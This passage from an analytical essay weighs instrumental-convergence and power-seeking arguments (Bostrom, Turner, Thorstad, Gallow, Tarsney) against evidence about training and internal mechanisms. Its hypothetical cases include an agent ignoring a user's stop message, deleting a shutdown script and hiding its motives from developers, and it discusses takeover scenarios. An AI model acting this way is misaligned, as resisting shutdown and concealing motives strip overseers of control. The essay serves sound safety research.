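Researchers can also intervene inside the network. They could record its activity in a run where the agent stops and copy part of that activity into a run where the agent would have continued. If the agent now stops, the copied activity is enough to change the behavior, although He and colleagues note that in such experiments other activity may also be enough. Finding a trace of the message in the network's activity would be weaker evidence, since the network might not use it.

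The developmental answer might be that training rewarded the agent for each corrected file and never included an interruption. Checking this requires the training data, the reward and saved copies of the network from different stages of training. The best test would be to repeat the training from the same starting weights, but add interruptions and reward the agent for stopping.

The answer to the evolution question might be that the developer reused a training environment from an earlier agent, which had sold well because it finished the tasks it started. The evidence would be records of which designs the developer kept and why, along with comparisons between related models. As with Tinbergen's gulls, these comparisons have to account for common ancestry, because five models trained on the same dataset are not five independent cases.

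The answer to the question about function depends on whose purpose we mean. Carrying on is not currently useful to the user, who may have had a good reason to say stop. It may be useful to the developer if a benchmark counts finished files. If the agent has a goal of correcting every file, carrying on also serves that goal, but the agent could behave the same way without it. Supporting a claim of current usefulness requires naming the beneficiary and comparing their outcomes when the agent stops and when it carries on.

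A selected effect needs evidence from training, and the same eight corrected files could have any of three histories.

| What happened in training | Is finishing the job despite a stop message a selected effect? |
|---|---|
| Stop messages arrived, and carrying on earned more reward than stopping | Yes |
| No stop messages arrived, but finishing jobs earned reward | No, but the behavior derives from a habit of finishing, which training did select |
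| Neither the response to the message nor anything it derives from earned reward | No |

The middle case is like the tits and the milk bottles. Training shaped the habit of finishing because finishing earned reward, and in a new situation that habit happens to result in overriding the user.

A behavior that training never rewarded, and that does not derive from one it did reward, can be useful to a goal without being a selected effect. Suppose the rare word "desist" in a user's message happens to make the network produce several pages of nonsense before it does anything else. Meanwhile, a script that the agent started earlier corrects the last eight files. The delay helps to get the job done, but the nonsense is a side effect of weight changes that training made for other reasons. Training never removed the mechanisms that would have failed to produce the nonsense, so its usefulness is little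 help in working out which mechanism the network has.

To show that the agent belongs in the top row, someone would have to find the interrupted jobs in the training record and show that carrying on earned more reward than stopping. They should then repeat the training without that advantage and see whether the agent still carries on.

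## What instrumental convergence establishes

The best-known argument that AI systems will resist shutdown starts from what would be useful to a system with almost any goal. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it cares only about coffee. A robot that sorts mail has the same reason. This is called instrumental convergence because the same instrumental goals (what an agent wants as a means) serve many different final goals (what it wants for its own sake). Unlike a claim that training taught an agent to ignore stop messages, this argument can be made without examining the training record.

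Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that certain "drives" will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, even systems with harmless goals. Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." A drive in this sense is a disposition, whereas the psychologists and ethologists who wrote of a parental drive usually meant an internal state. Explaining a system's refusal to shut down by its self-preservation drive would therefore be circular, since the drive is only the tendency to refuse. And if a tendency appears in systems of any design, we can't learn anything about a system's design by observing it.

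Critics of the thesis usually start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's statement of it in *The superintelligent will* (2012). Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. We may then have no idea what a very intelligent system's final goal is, but we can supposedly still predict some of the means it will use. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

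### From "useful" to "will pursue"

Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if attaining it would raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims here. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization, and Thorstad finds the same inference in many later writers.

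The step from "this would be useful to the agent" to "the agent will pursue it" needs an argument, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with no risk of getting caught. Even an agent with a single goal may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources or improve its own thinking would only delay the milk. Similarly, being a billionaire would help Gallow, but Gallow doesn't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

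Gallow thinks the phrase "the AI will be incentivized to get resources" hides this gap. It can mean that having the resources would be useful, which is easy to show, or that trying to get them would be rational, which depends on the downsides, the risks and the alternatives. Some people answer that the downsides would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so calling the downsides small already assumes something about its desires. This reply seems only partly right, because a more capable system would get the same resources faster and fail less often, and delay and failure are downsides under many goals. That makes Goal Pursuit more plausible in some situations, but it still doesn't follow from Goal Realization.

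Goal Realization is also unclear about what it means to "promote" a goal, which could mean raising the probability of achieving it or something else. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this.

Thorstad mainly challenges a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. People who worry about catastrophe need this claim, but it doesn't follow from Goal Pursuit, just as very few people try to rule the world even though nearly everyone pursues money.

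### The theorem of Turner and colleagues

In 2021 Alexander Turner and four colleagues turned part of the argument into mathematics. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a plain summary. A state's "power" is its average value across a wide range of reward functions, and the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move toward states with high power. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.)

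In their model, an agent moves from state to state and receives a reward *R*(*s*) for being in state *s*. A reward that is *t* steps away counts for only *γ*ᵗ of its size, where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1. If *V*(*s*) is the total that the best policy would collect from *s* onward, then

Power(*s*) = [(1 − *γ*) / *γ*] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average is over the reward functions we think the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as *γ* approaches 1.

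Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down gets the same reward *r* at every step forever, so *V* is *r*/(1 − *γ*), and the power of the shutdown state is the average of *r*, or 1/2. If the agent can instead choose among three permanent outcomes, the power of its state is the average of the highest of the three rewards, or 3/4.

The theorem about choices doesn't depend on rewards having this particular distribution, and counting rankings shows why. Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and then choose among three outcomes, A, B and C. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank shutdown and these three outcomes without ties. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, because the other three can follow it in 3 × 2 × 1 orders. In the remaining 18, the best outcome is A, B or C, and the agent has to stay on to get it. Swapping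 shutdown with A in any ranking that has shutdown first produces a ranking that has A first, and the same works for B and C. Each ranking with shutdown first therefore corresponds to three in which the agent has to stay on to get the best outcome.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose two acts each lead to a region of states, and the agent can enter each region only through that act. Suppose also that one region contains a relabeled copy of everything in the other. Then, whatever we believe about the agent's rewards, swapping the rewards among the states favors the act with more options at least as often as it favors the other.

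The 18 are possible goals, and the count concerns the best choice for each goal. It doesn't describe any process inside an agent. One agent might stay on because it has compared all four outcomes. Another might follow a fixed table of moves, and a third might have nothing in it that responds to the shutdown option at all. If each of them does what is best for its goal, the theorem treats them alike. They needn't even want the same thing, since a third of the 18 rankings put A first, a third B and a third C. "Shutdown avoidance" is therefore a functional category, like "parental behavior", and agents that belong to it may have nothing in common except that they stay on. (Turner's later argument about how an AI selects plans comes closer to a claim about mechanism.)

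Some uses of the theorem also require more than it proves. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but, as Thorstad notes, they offered no extended argument for this. An agent might keep its options open so that it can help people.

### Two objections to counting

Thorstad tests the theorem by replacing the single shutdown state with a large region called Dreamland. Every state in Dreamland is harmless, such as counting sheep, and an agent that enters can move freely among these states but can never leave. If Dreamland has 12 outcomes and the world outside still has 3, the best of the 15 lies in Dreamland in 12 cases out of 15. By the same reasoning that made agents look likely to resist shutdown, most agents would now enter Dreamland.

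Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem can respond in two ways. They can accept the result, but then developers could easily fix the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 12 states are much alike and value them about equally. This response is more sensible, and Thorstad has some sympathy for it, but it means giving up the count. If the agent treats Dreamland as a single outcome, 18 of the 24 rankings are again against entering. If it also doesn't care which of A, B and C it gets, there are only two outcomes to rank, and neither is favored. The result depends on how finely we divide the world, and the theorem doesn't determine which division matches what a real agent cares about.

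Thorstad also objects that counting possible goals does not tell us which goals an actual agent has. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. One of the crimes comes first in 18 of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes. That does not mean Thorstad had a three-in-four chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing does not produce rankings at random, and neither does training. Thorstad (2024) made an earlier version of this argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objecting that such theorems assume almost nothing about the designers, when the question is what will happen given the choices that designers make.

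This objection is right about what the theorem proves, but it isn't reassuring by itself, because training can make goals that favor shutdown either more or less common. If developers reward an agent only for finished tasks and never for stopping, those goals might turn up much less often than 6 times in 24. To find out, we would have to study the training rather than the list of possible goals.

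### Tarsney's partial defense

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) answers Gallow and the 2024 version of Thorstad's argument. Tarsney looks for a version of the thesis that holds for agents whose goals we know nothing about, but doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe or argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, where a result may be a mixture of outcomes with different probabilities. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if it offers every result the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose the position with more power, provided that it maximizes expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Survival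 roughly fits this description because a surviving agent could do nothing, which would have about the same results as its destruction, but could also do other things.

This version doesn't require treating different outcomes as interchangeable. Suppose the agent in the earlier example can stay on and still shut itself down later. Staying on keeps shutdown, A, B and C available, while shutting down leaves only shutdown. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, staying on is better for 18 of the rankings and equally good for the other 6. Similarly, if the agent can enter Dreamland at any time, it loses nothing by staying outside for now, however many states Dreamland has. If the entrance is about to close, each choice rules out something that the other allows, and no prediction follows from this version of the thesis.

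It also gives some support to Goal Pursuit, because an agent that values a position more will accept some risk to reach it. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 0.5 and its best alternative at 0.8, and trying for the alternative carries a risk *p* of an outcome worth 0. Trying is better if (1 − *p*) × 0.8 > 0.5, which holds when *p* is below 37.5 percent. For an agent that values the alternative at 0.51, the limit is about 2 percent. We can't determine from the theorem alone which kind of agent we have.

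Tarsney admits that real choices rarely fit the simple case, because nearly every action closes off some possibilities, and also proves that no measure of power can rank all positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. In a version of the proof with four outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

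| Option | Agent that values one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1 | Agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Favor one outcome | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent wants the power to prevent a disaster if it is easy to please, or to pursue a prize if it is hard to please. We can't predict which power an agent will choose without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

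Tarsney thinks the thesis is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Pursuing such power would be attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. In a world of many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything, the thesis may predict very little.

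### What survives when desires are random

Gallow asks which choices rational agents would tend to make if we knew nothing about their desires. Gallow draws the desires of a hypothetical agent, Sia, at random, so no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy them, and we can't infer how much Sia values one world from how much it values another. Sia can also care about its actions as well as their outcomes. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to take over the planet.

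If Sia makes a single choice between two acts, its desires are just as likely to favor either one, even if one of the acts is acquiring resources. But resources are useful because of what an agent can do with them afterward, and a single choice leaves that out, so Gallow also studies choices made in sequence. Gallow finds three biases across the two kinds of decision.

- **Leaving less to chance.** When an act has one predictable result, Sia may love or hate that result. When an act could lead to many results, the good and bad ones partly cancel out and its expected value is usually middling. With three or more options, the predictable act is therefore more likely to be the best (and also more likely to be the worst). In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing the three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.
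- **Keeping its desires.** Suppose Sia can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping them gives it the better of two worlds, and changing them gives it a third. If Sia's values for the three worlds are independent draws from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three.
- **Having more choices later.** Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With ten prizes valued in the same random way, the first is the best only one time in ten, so Sia will usually wait.

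Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or better thinking. He gives an example to show that a preference for more choices doesn't imply a preference for survival. An agent called Sia can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or it can play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying and the same choice again if it survives. If Sia's desires are random, it is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

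This is consistent with Tarsney's result on survival. In Tarsney's case, the survivor can do everything the destroyed agent could and more. In Gallow's game, the safe option guarantees survival but allows no further choices. Whether staying alive is the more useful choice depends on the decision the agent faces, so "a wide range of situations" in Bostrom's wording matters as much as "a wide range of final goals."

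Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". People asked to pick a number up to a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to choose either. It is also unclear whether these biases would lead Sia to harm people. A world without people might offer fewer choices, since other agents often create decisions for us to make.

### Does a rational agent have to keep its goals?

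Gallow's calculation about desires assumes that Sia judges its future by the desires it has now. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it.

A critic illustrates this in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue. According to the paper, she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time.

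The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing. Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure that you will later lack the means to your goal, but they make an exception when the means you will lack is the goal itself, because the failure comes only after the goal is gone. The critic answers that irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to your goal, and Marian does this while she still has the goal.

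The critic seems right about any agent that ranks its options by how well they serve its present goal. If *G*₀ measures how well a state satisfies the goal the agent has now, and *Gₜ* how well it satisfies whatever goal the agent has at time *t*, such an agent tries to maximize

*G*₀(*s*₁) + *G*₀(*s*₂) + …

and pressing the button gives a higher total. An agent that maximizes

*G*₁(*s*₁) + *G*₂(*s*₂) + …

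has no such reason to press it. As another commenter points out, it would rather switch to a goal that is very easy to achieve. One of the paper's authors responds that the argument doesn't assume either formula and doesn't predict that agents will change their goals. The author also grants that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and that AI systems might keep their goals for other reasons.

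Both sides accept that keeping a goal helps an agent achieve it. Whether the agent will act to keep the goal depends on the mechanism by which it evaluates its future, and we can't infer that mechanism just from the fact that keeping the goal is useful.

### The sense of function in the thesis

When defenders of instrumental convergence say that staying on is useful, they mean that it currently serves an agent's goal. They are not describing a selected effect, since the count of 18 rankings out of 24 would be the same for an agent someone assembled by hand a minute ago. They are not describing a causal role either, since they don't refer to any part of the agent in their argument.

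The usefulness of carrying on also depends on the agent having a suitable goal. If the agent that kept correcting spelling had only a habit of opening the next file, it may have had no goal that carrying on would serve.

Because the thesis covers a wide range of goals, the behavior is easier to predict but is weaker evidence of the goal behind it. If an optimal agent stays on in the four-outcome example, we can rule out the 6 rankings that put shutdown first. But agents that want A, B or C would all have stayed on, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is 1 for any two of these goals, and we know no more than before about which of them the agent has.

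## What must be added to reach conclusions about internal mechanisms

At least four additional premises must hold to get from the claim that staying switched on would be useful for most goals to the conclusion that a particular language model contains a self-preserving mechanism. Such a mechanism would be an internal state or process that responds to threats to the model's operation and produces actions that prevent them. The premises are needed because the claim is about what currently serves an agent's goal, while the conclusion is about the inside of one network.

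1. The network chooses its acts by their outcomes. It represents what would follow from an act, and this affects the choice.
2. It met threats of shutdown in training, or it plans for them when they arise.
3. Training favored avoiding shutdown, or planning that leads to it, and not something that merely went along with it, such as a habit of finishing tasks.
4. One internal cause operates in many settings, for example when a user says stop, when a timer is about to cut the power and when the developer plans to replace the model.

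A network could satisfy some of these and not others. It also matters how the network came to respond to threats. If it learned to avoid shutdown during training, it may have a mechanism specific to that. If it instead infers in the moment that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task, it is using a general ability to plan, and nothing in it needs to concern survival until a threat appears.

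### How goals become plans

Alexander Turner, who led the work on the 2021 theorem, later objected to the common description of instrumental convergence as a fact about the space of possible plans and not about an AI's psychology. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how the AI computes its next action. Rob Bensinger had given a detailed version of the view Turner objected to, using plans that would achieve something enormously ambitious, such as running a human brain on a computer. Bensinger thinks that if we picked one of these plans at random, weighting them by length, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

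Turner replies that an AI needs some rule for choosing among plans, and that picking at random is already an assumption about the rule. Turner contrasts a pure success-maximizer, which takes the plan most likely to succeed, with a planner that first rejects unsafe plans and then takes the best of the rest. Suppose an agent has to finish a long calculation overnight, and its best plan succeeds 97 percent of the time if it disables the off switch but 90 percent if it leaves the switch alone. The success-maximizer disables the switch, while the other planner leaves it alone and accepts a chance of success that is 7 percentage points lower. The world determines the size of this reduction, which Turner calls the alignment tax, but the agent's rule for choosing plans determines whether it accepts the reduction. Turner grants that if no safe plan could succeed at all, the danger would lie in attempting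 the task.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the mathematics behind this. It uses the example of the video-game character Pac-Man at a fork. On the left a ghost will kill him, and on the right he can go on to a cherry or an apple. If he maximizes utility, the count works as it did for shutdown, and death comes first in only two of the six possible rankings. But he need not maximize anything. If his rule has a setting from 1 to 6 and sends him to the ghost only when the setting is 1, he survives under five of the six settings. Turner and Tadepalli call both rules "retargetable", because they can rearrange any setting that leads to the ghost so that it leads to fruit. The result doesn't apply to a "stubborn" rule that always sends him to the ghost, because that rule is not retargetable.

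This result is broader than the 2021 theorem because it doesn't require optimal behavior. For the same reason, it can't support the premise that a network chooses based on outcomes. A rule that looks up a number and represents nothing about death also avoids death under most settings.

Turner and Tadepalli also describe retargetability as a property of the training process, not of the trained network. A training process is retargetable if a different reward would have produced a network that behaves differently. For example, one older learning algorithm explores so poorly that it can't train an agent to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever reward lies outside. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and speculate that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents for most reward functions. Even if that is true, the reward function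 that developers actually use may be an exception.

A commenter on Turner's argument defended counting with an analogy. Two containers of gas share an open sliding door. Anyone who closes the door will find gas on both sides, and a good first explanation is that very few arrangements of the molecules put nearly all of them on one side. A device that tracked the molecules and moved the door fast enough could collect nearly all the gas on one side, but the explanation is still right for ordinary doors. Similarly, if most programs that achieve some ambitious result also kill people, this may be a good first explanation of why a particular program kills people, even though a safe one could exist. The commenter claimed only that Turner had not ruled out AI being like the gas.

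Counting the possible arrangements of a gas explains why it fills two connected containers, but only if nothing sorts the molecules between them. Training does sort networks, so it is more like a device that sorts molecules than an ordinary door. However, it sorts networks only by behavior that developers observe and score. For situations that never came up, counting the possibilities may give the best first guess available. That would still be a guess about behavior rather than internal mechanisms, just as counting the arrangements of a gas doesn't tell us where any one molecule is.

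Turner's argument doesn't support conclusions about internal mechanisms either. Another commenter pointed out that "psychology" in Turner's sense covers any restriction on how the AI might behave, so it isn't directly about internal computation. For example, one network might avoid unsafe plans by checking each plan for harm, while another might never generate such plans.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that instrumental goals follow from the kind of thing an AI system is. Aristotle distinguished natural things, such as plants, which have ends of their own, from artifacts, which get their ends from makers and users. A carpenter who sets out to make a bed has to make it stable, roughly level and big enough. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity, because these features are necessary only if we suppose the end. Fourie treats AI systems as artifacts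 that get their ends from design, training and deployment. If a system has to plan far ahead where resources are limited, acquiring resources can become necessary for its end even though no designer asked for it. Fourie also describes an accidental route, in which the training data, a user's request and some feature of the infrastructure happen to combine into behavior that looks like the pursuit of an instrumental goal. Fourie concludes that developers can't remove such behavior like a bug, so they should manage it, for instance by shortening the period over which a system plans.

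Fourie treats words such as "pursuit" as "functional descriptions", so Fourie makes no claim about a network's inner workings. The argument may also support less about behavior than Fourie suggests. A bed has to be level, but a tilted bed doesn't level itself; the carpenter has to do that. Similarly, a robot has to keep running to fetch coffee, but its engineers can ensure that by giving it a good battery. A hypothetical necessity is a condition that must hold for the system to succeed. Whether the system itself brings that condition about depends on what training has produced.

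### Threats in training and threats that are new

The LessWrong post *Against Instrumental Convergence* distinguishes the training program, which does maximize something, from the agent it produces. If someone switches the agent off in some training episodes and it then scores nothing, training will produce an agent that resists being switched off. If training contains no such episodes, the agent probably won't resist, according to the post. The post gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. A variant that also tried to get more computers would have gained nothing in the simulated games, and would most likely have lost and disappeared.

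One commenter replied that an agent may need only "backchaining", or reasoning backward from a result to the steps that would produce it. Gaining power is a step toward many results, and backchaining is so useful that most capable programs probably do some of it. The post's author answered with the example of a chess program that backchains from a win but searches only through chess moves, so its search never includes drugging its opponent or stopping someone from turning it off.

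The chess program shows that a system can choose by outcomes and still have no way of planning against shutdown. Language-model agents are less limited in this way, because they can often run commands on the computer they work on and their training text contains plenty about how computers shut down. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a useful standard called strategic awareness. A system with strategic awareness could predict the effects of preventing its own shutdown as accurately as a person could, and it uses that knowledge when it makes plans. Anyone can check the predictions by asking the system, but it is much harder to check whether they affect its plans, because a network may be able to describe a shutdown accurately without using that knowledge to decide what to do next.

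The 2021 theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is about optimal policies, and the paper leaves learned policies to future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) study learned policies in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They start with all the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning every reward function for which its behavior in training was optimal. Usually more than one goal fits. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When experimenters placed the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

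Now suppose the trained agent reaches a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and where it can't get back to anything it met in training. Training put no limits on how much it values these new states. If we swap the values of two of them, we therefore get another goal that fits the training equally well. The agent can shut down only once, but it can return to some of the other states again and again. Say that a goal gives shutdown a value of 5 and one of those states a value of 1, and that the repeated visits, discounted for delay, are worth three single visits. Shutting down then wins by 5 to 3. After a swap, carrying on wins by 15 to 1. If there are *n* states like this, every goal that favors shutdown has *n* counterparts that favor carrying on, so at least

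*n* / (*n* + 1)

of the goals favor carrying on. That is three quarters for 3 states and 99 percent for 99 states.

This partly answers Thorstad's objection that such theorems ignore training. An agent can behave perfectly in training and still have a goal that favors avoiding shutdown later. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has learned a goal, so their result gives no reason to think it has one. They also assume that training picks the goal at random from those that fit, and that no value is negative. The last assumption matters because swapping negative values may not change which option wins. If shutdown is worth −1 and the other state −2, with the same three visits, shutting down wins by −1 to −6. After the swap it still wins, by −2 to −3.

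Krakovna and Kramar call these simplifying assumptions and would like others to relax them. For language models, the most doubtful is probably the assumption that the new situation is completely separate from training. A request that a model has never seen usually resembles thousands that it has, and the model may well treat the new states like the old ones.

### What training favored

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that training would strengthen goals that motivate power-seeking. A model with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, and the high reward it earned would reinforce the goal. This could happen, but only in a model that already has the goal. Reward strengthens whatever produced the good behavior, which in another model could be a habit of behaving well.

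*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* works through a similar case. A coding agent earns reward for every test its program passes, plus a score from a second model that judges its answers. The essay asks which computations inside the agent lead to behavior that gets those same computations strengthened, and finds three kinds that could all do as well as possible:

- The agent may seek reward itself, or something close to it, such as keeping its influence over later behavior.
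- It may have some distant goal, such as making paperclips, and earn reward so that training leaves it in a position to pursue that goal.
- It may have a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together earn full reward.

The training record could be the same in all three cases. The essay gives some reasons to expect one over another, but they conflict. A patchwork is quick to run, but it does worse whenever training moves to a new kind of task, so varied training favors more general motives. Another counting argument favors distant goals, because there are many more of them than ways of seeking reward.

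The follow-up post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why the difference matters. Suppose a model cheats on its coding tests because it seeks reward. A more capable model with the same motive might find quite new ways to get reward, including manipulating people. A model that cheats because of a patchwork of motives that training tuned to those tests is unlikely to do anything so new.

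Developers can tell some of these motives apart by credibly offering the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that seeks reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away, whereas a model that wants to keep its influence should decline to avoid revealing its motive. Accepting is more informative than declining, because a well-behaved model would also decline.

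Training could also turn a useful means into an end. *What goals will AIs have?* suggests that a model may come to pursue things that accompanied reward in training, such as power or resources. If an agent earned reward only while it was running, it might come to value running for its own sake. But many other things also accompanied reward, such as opening the next file. To find out which of these the network learned, someone would have to separate them by rewarding it in some episodes for stopping early.

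### One cause or several

Carlsmith's *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* describes two ways a network might be goal-directed. In the clean case, one part holds the goal, and another part, with the knowledge and the reasoning, works toward whatever that goal is. In the messy case, the network has a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, with no clear line between its goals, beliefs and skills. Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also sometimes take a cookie without deciding to.

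In a clean network, a single cause is quite plausible because the same planner could identify a stop message, a timer and a replacement model as threats to its goal. A messy network might respond to them for three different reasons. It might continue past the stop message out of habit, treat the timer as a fault to repair, and respond to news of a replacement with the sort of plea people write when they are about to lose their jobs. An observer could reasonably group all three responses under "self-preservation", but that would be a functional category.

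Carlsmith thinks that pressure during training to adapt to many environments favors explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to be quick in a limited range of environments favors rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons about every trade, although the instincts might fail in another market. Developers want both flexibility and speed, so training seems likely to produce some mixture of explicit reasoning and rules of thumb.

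*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a skeptical essay about two well-known accounts of how AI might seize control, adds a point of logic. Let *P*(*e*, *o*) mean that a model pursues outcome *o* in episode *e*. Arguments about capable AI often support the claim on the left, but both accounts need the one on the right:

∀*e* ∃*o* *P*(*e*, *o*)  versus  ∃*o* ∀*e* *P*(*e*, *o*)

A model can pursue some outcome in every episode without pursuing the same outcome in every episode. An assistant might set reminders on Monday so that a user gets to a meeting on time, and investigate a scientific question on Tuesday. It has a goal each day, and that goal may concern events long after the conversation ends, but no goal carries over from one day to the next.

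This is a strong objection to the idea that a model pursues a secret goal throughout its training. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a model avoids shutdown within a task, because an assistant whose goal lasts only for today still has a reason to keep running today. The same planning ability could serve many temporary goals.

Researchers could test for a common cause much as they would with hormones in gulls, but by suppressing internal activity that accompanies resistance in one setting and checking whether resistance also falls in the others. If only the response to the stop message changed, the network would have no shared mechanism for self-preservation, at least none that depends on that activity.

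### When the mechanism can be left open

We often predict what people and firms will do without knowing how they work inside. If a shop's costs go up, we expect its prices to rise, whoever sets them and however they do it. Carlsmith says that most discussion of AI alignment relies on the same kind of prediction as economics, game theory and ordinary social life. If an agent wants X and knows that Y leads to X, we should expect it to do Y. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking builds this into its standard, which a system meets if it does "actually this, or close enough to make no predictive difference".

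The strongest case for leaving the mechanism unspecified is probably in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. The essay defines wanting entirely by behavior. We don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, and we could say so without making any claim about its insides. A long project in the real world keeps running into surprises, and an agent that switches to another goal after each one will not finish. An agent that finishes must therefore keep returning to its target despite obstacles, which can include someone trying to shut it down. AI agents have become far better at long tasks since the essay appeared in 2023, so by this argument we should expect more of this persistence from them now.

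A reviewer of the essay pointed out two gaps. The agent might also want to act with integrity, and that desire might outweigh its persistence when the two conflict. Or its persistence might not extend to situations unlike those in training, depending on the mechanism behind it. Two agents can overcome the same hundred obstacles in training and then treat a shutdown differently, because one learned about obstacles in general and the other learned a separate solution to each.

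*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts much of this way of predicting. In its example, a rat has learned to walk three steps and press a lever when it hears a note. If we move the rat back to six steps away, it might walk three steps and paw the air, or walk all six and press the lever. If we expect the second, we are treating the rat as an agent with a goal, and we have good reason to do so if the prediction turns out right. The essay expects future AI systems to be flexible in this way. It doubts the stronger assumption that a model has lasting preferences about the state of the world and chooses each output because it best satisfies them. We can always find some utility function that fits a model's past behavior, but that doesn't mean the model works by maximizing one. Carlsmith has related doubts, and lists confusion about goal-directedness among the most likely ways the whole discussion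 of alignment could be badly mistaken.

It seems reasonable to predict an agent's behavior without knowing the mechanism when the agent has already reached the same end despite many different obstacles and the next obstacle is of a familiar kind. This is much riskier when nobody has observed the agent in a similar situation, as with the birds that fed equally well in uniform patches but behaved differently in mixed ones. People are also easier to predict because we have known many of them and they are built much as we are, whereas a new network may share neither our mechanisms nor those of the previous network.

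### Four mechanisms for one act

Suppose an agent processing a long batch of records finds a script that will shut it down before the batch is done. It deletes the script and finishes the batch. The case and the predictions in the table are invented, but the predictions follow fairly directly from each mechanism. In the last row, the network treats the user's instruction to finish the batch as taking priority over a script that nobody mentioned.

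| What produced the act | If another agent will finish the batch | If shutdown comes in an unfamiliar form | If the notice reads like a robot story | If a clear rule says shutdown comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning from a goal of getting the batch done | Leaves the script alone | Looks for a new way to prevent it | Little change | Still deletes the script, unless it also aims to follow rules |
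| A learned habit of removing whatever blocks a task | Deletes the script | Does nothing | Little change | Deletes the script |
| Imitation of human text | Depends on what usually happens in similar text | Acts only if similar text suggests how | Deletes the script more often | Depends on how characters in similar text treat rules |
| A reading of which instruction has priority | Probably deletes the script, since its own instruction still stands | Prevents it if it can see how | Little change | Leaves the script alone |

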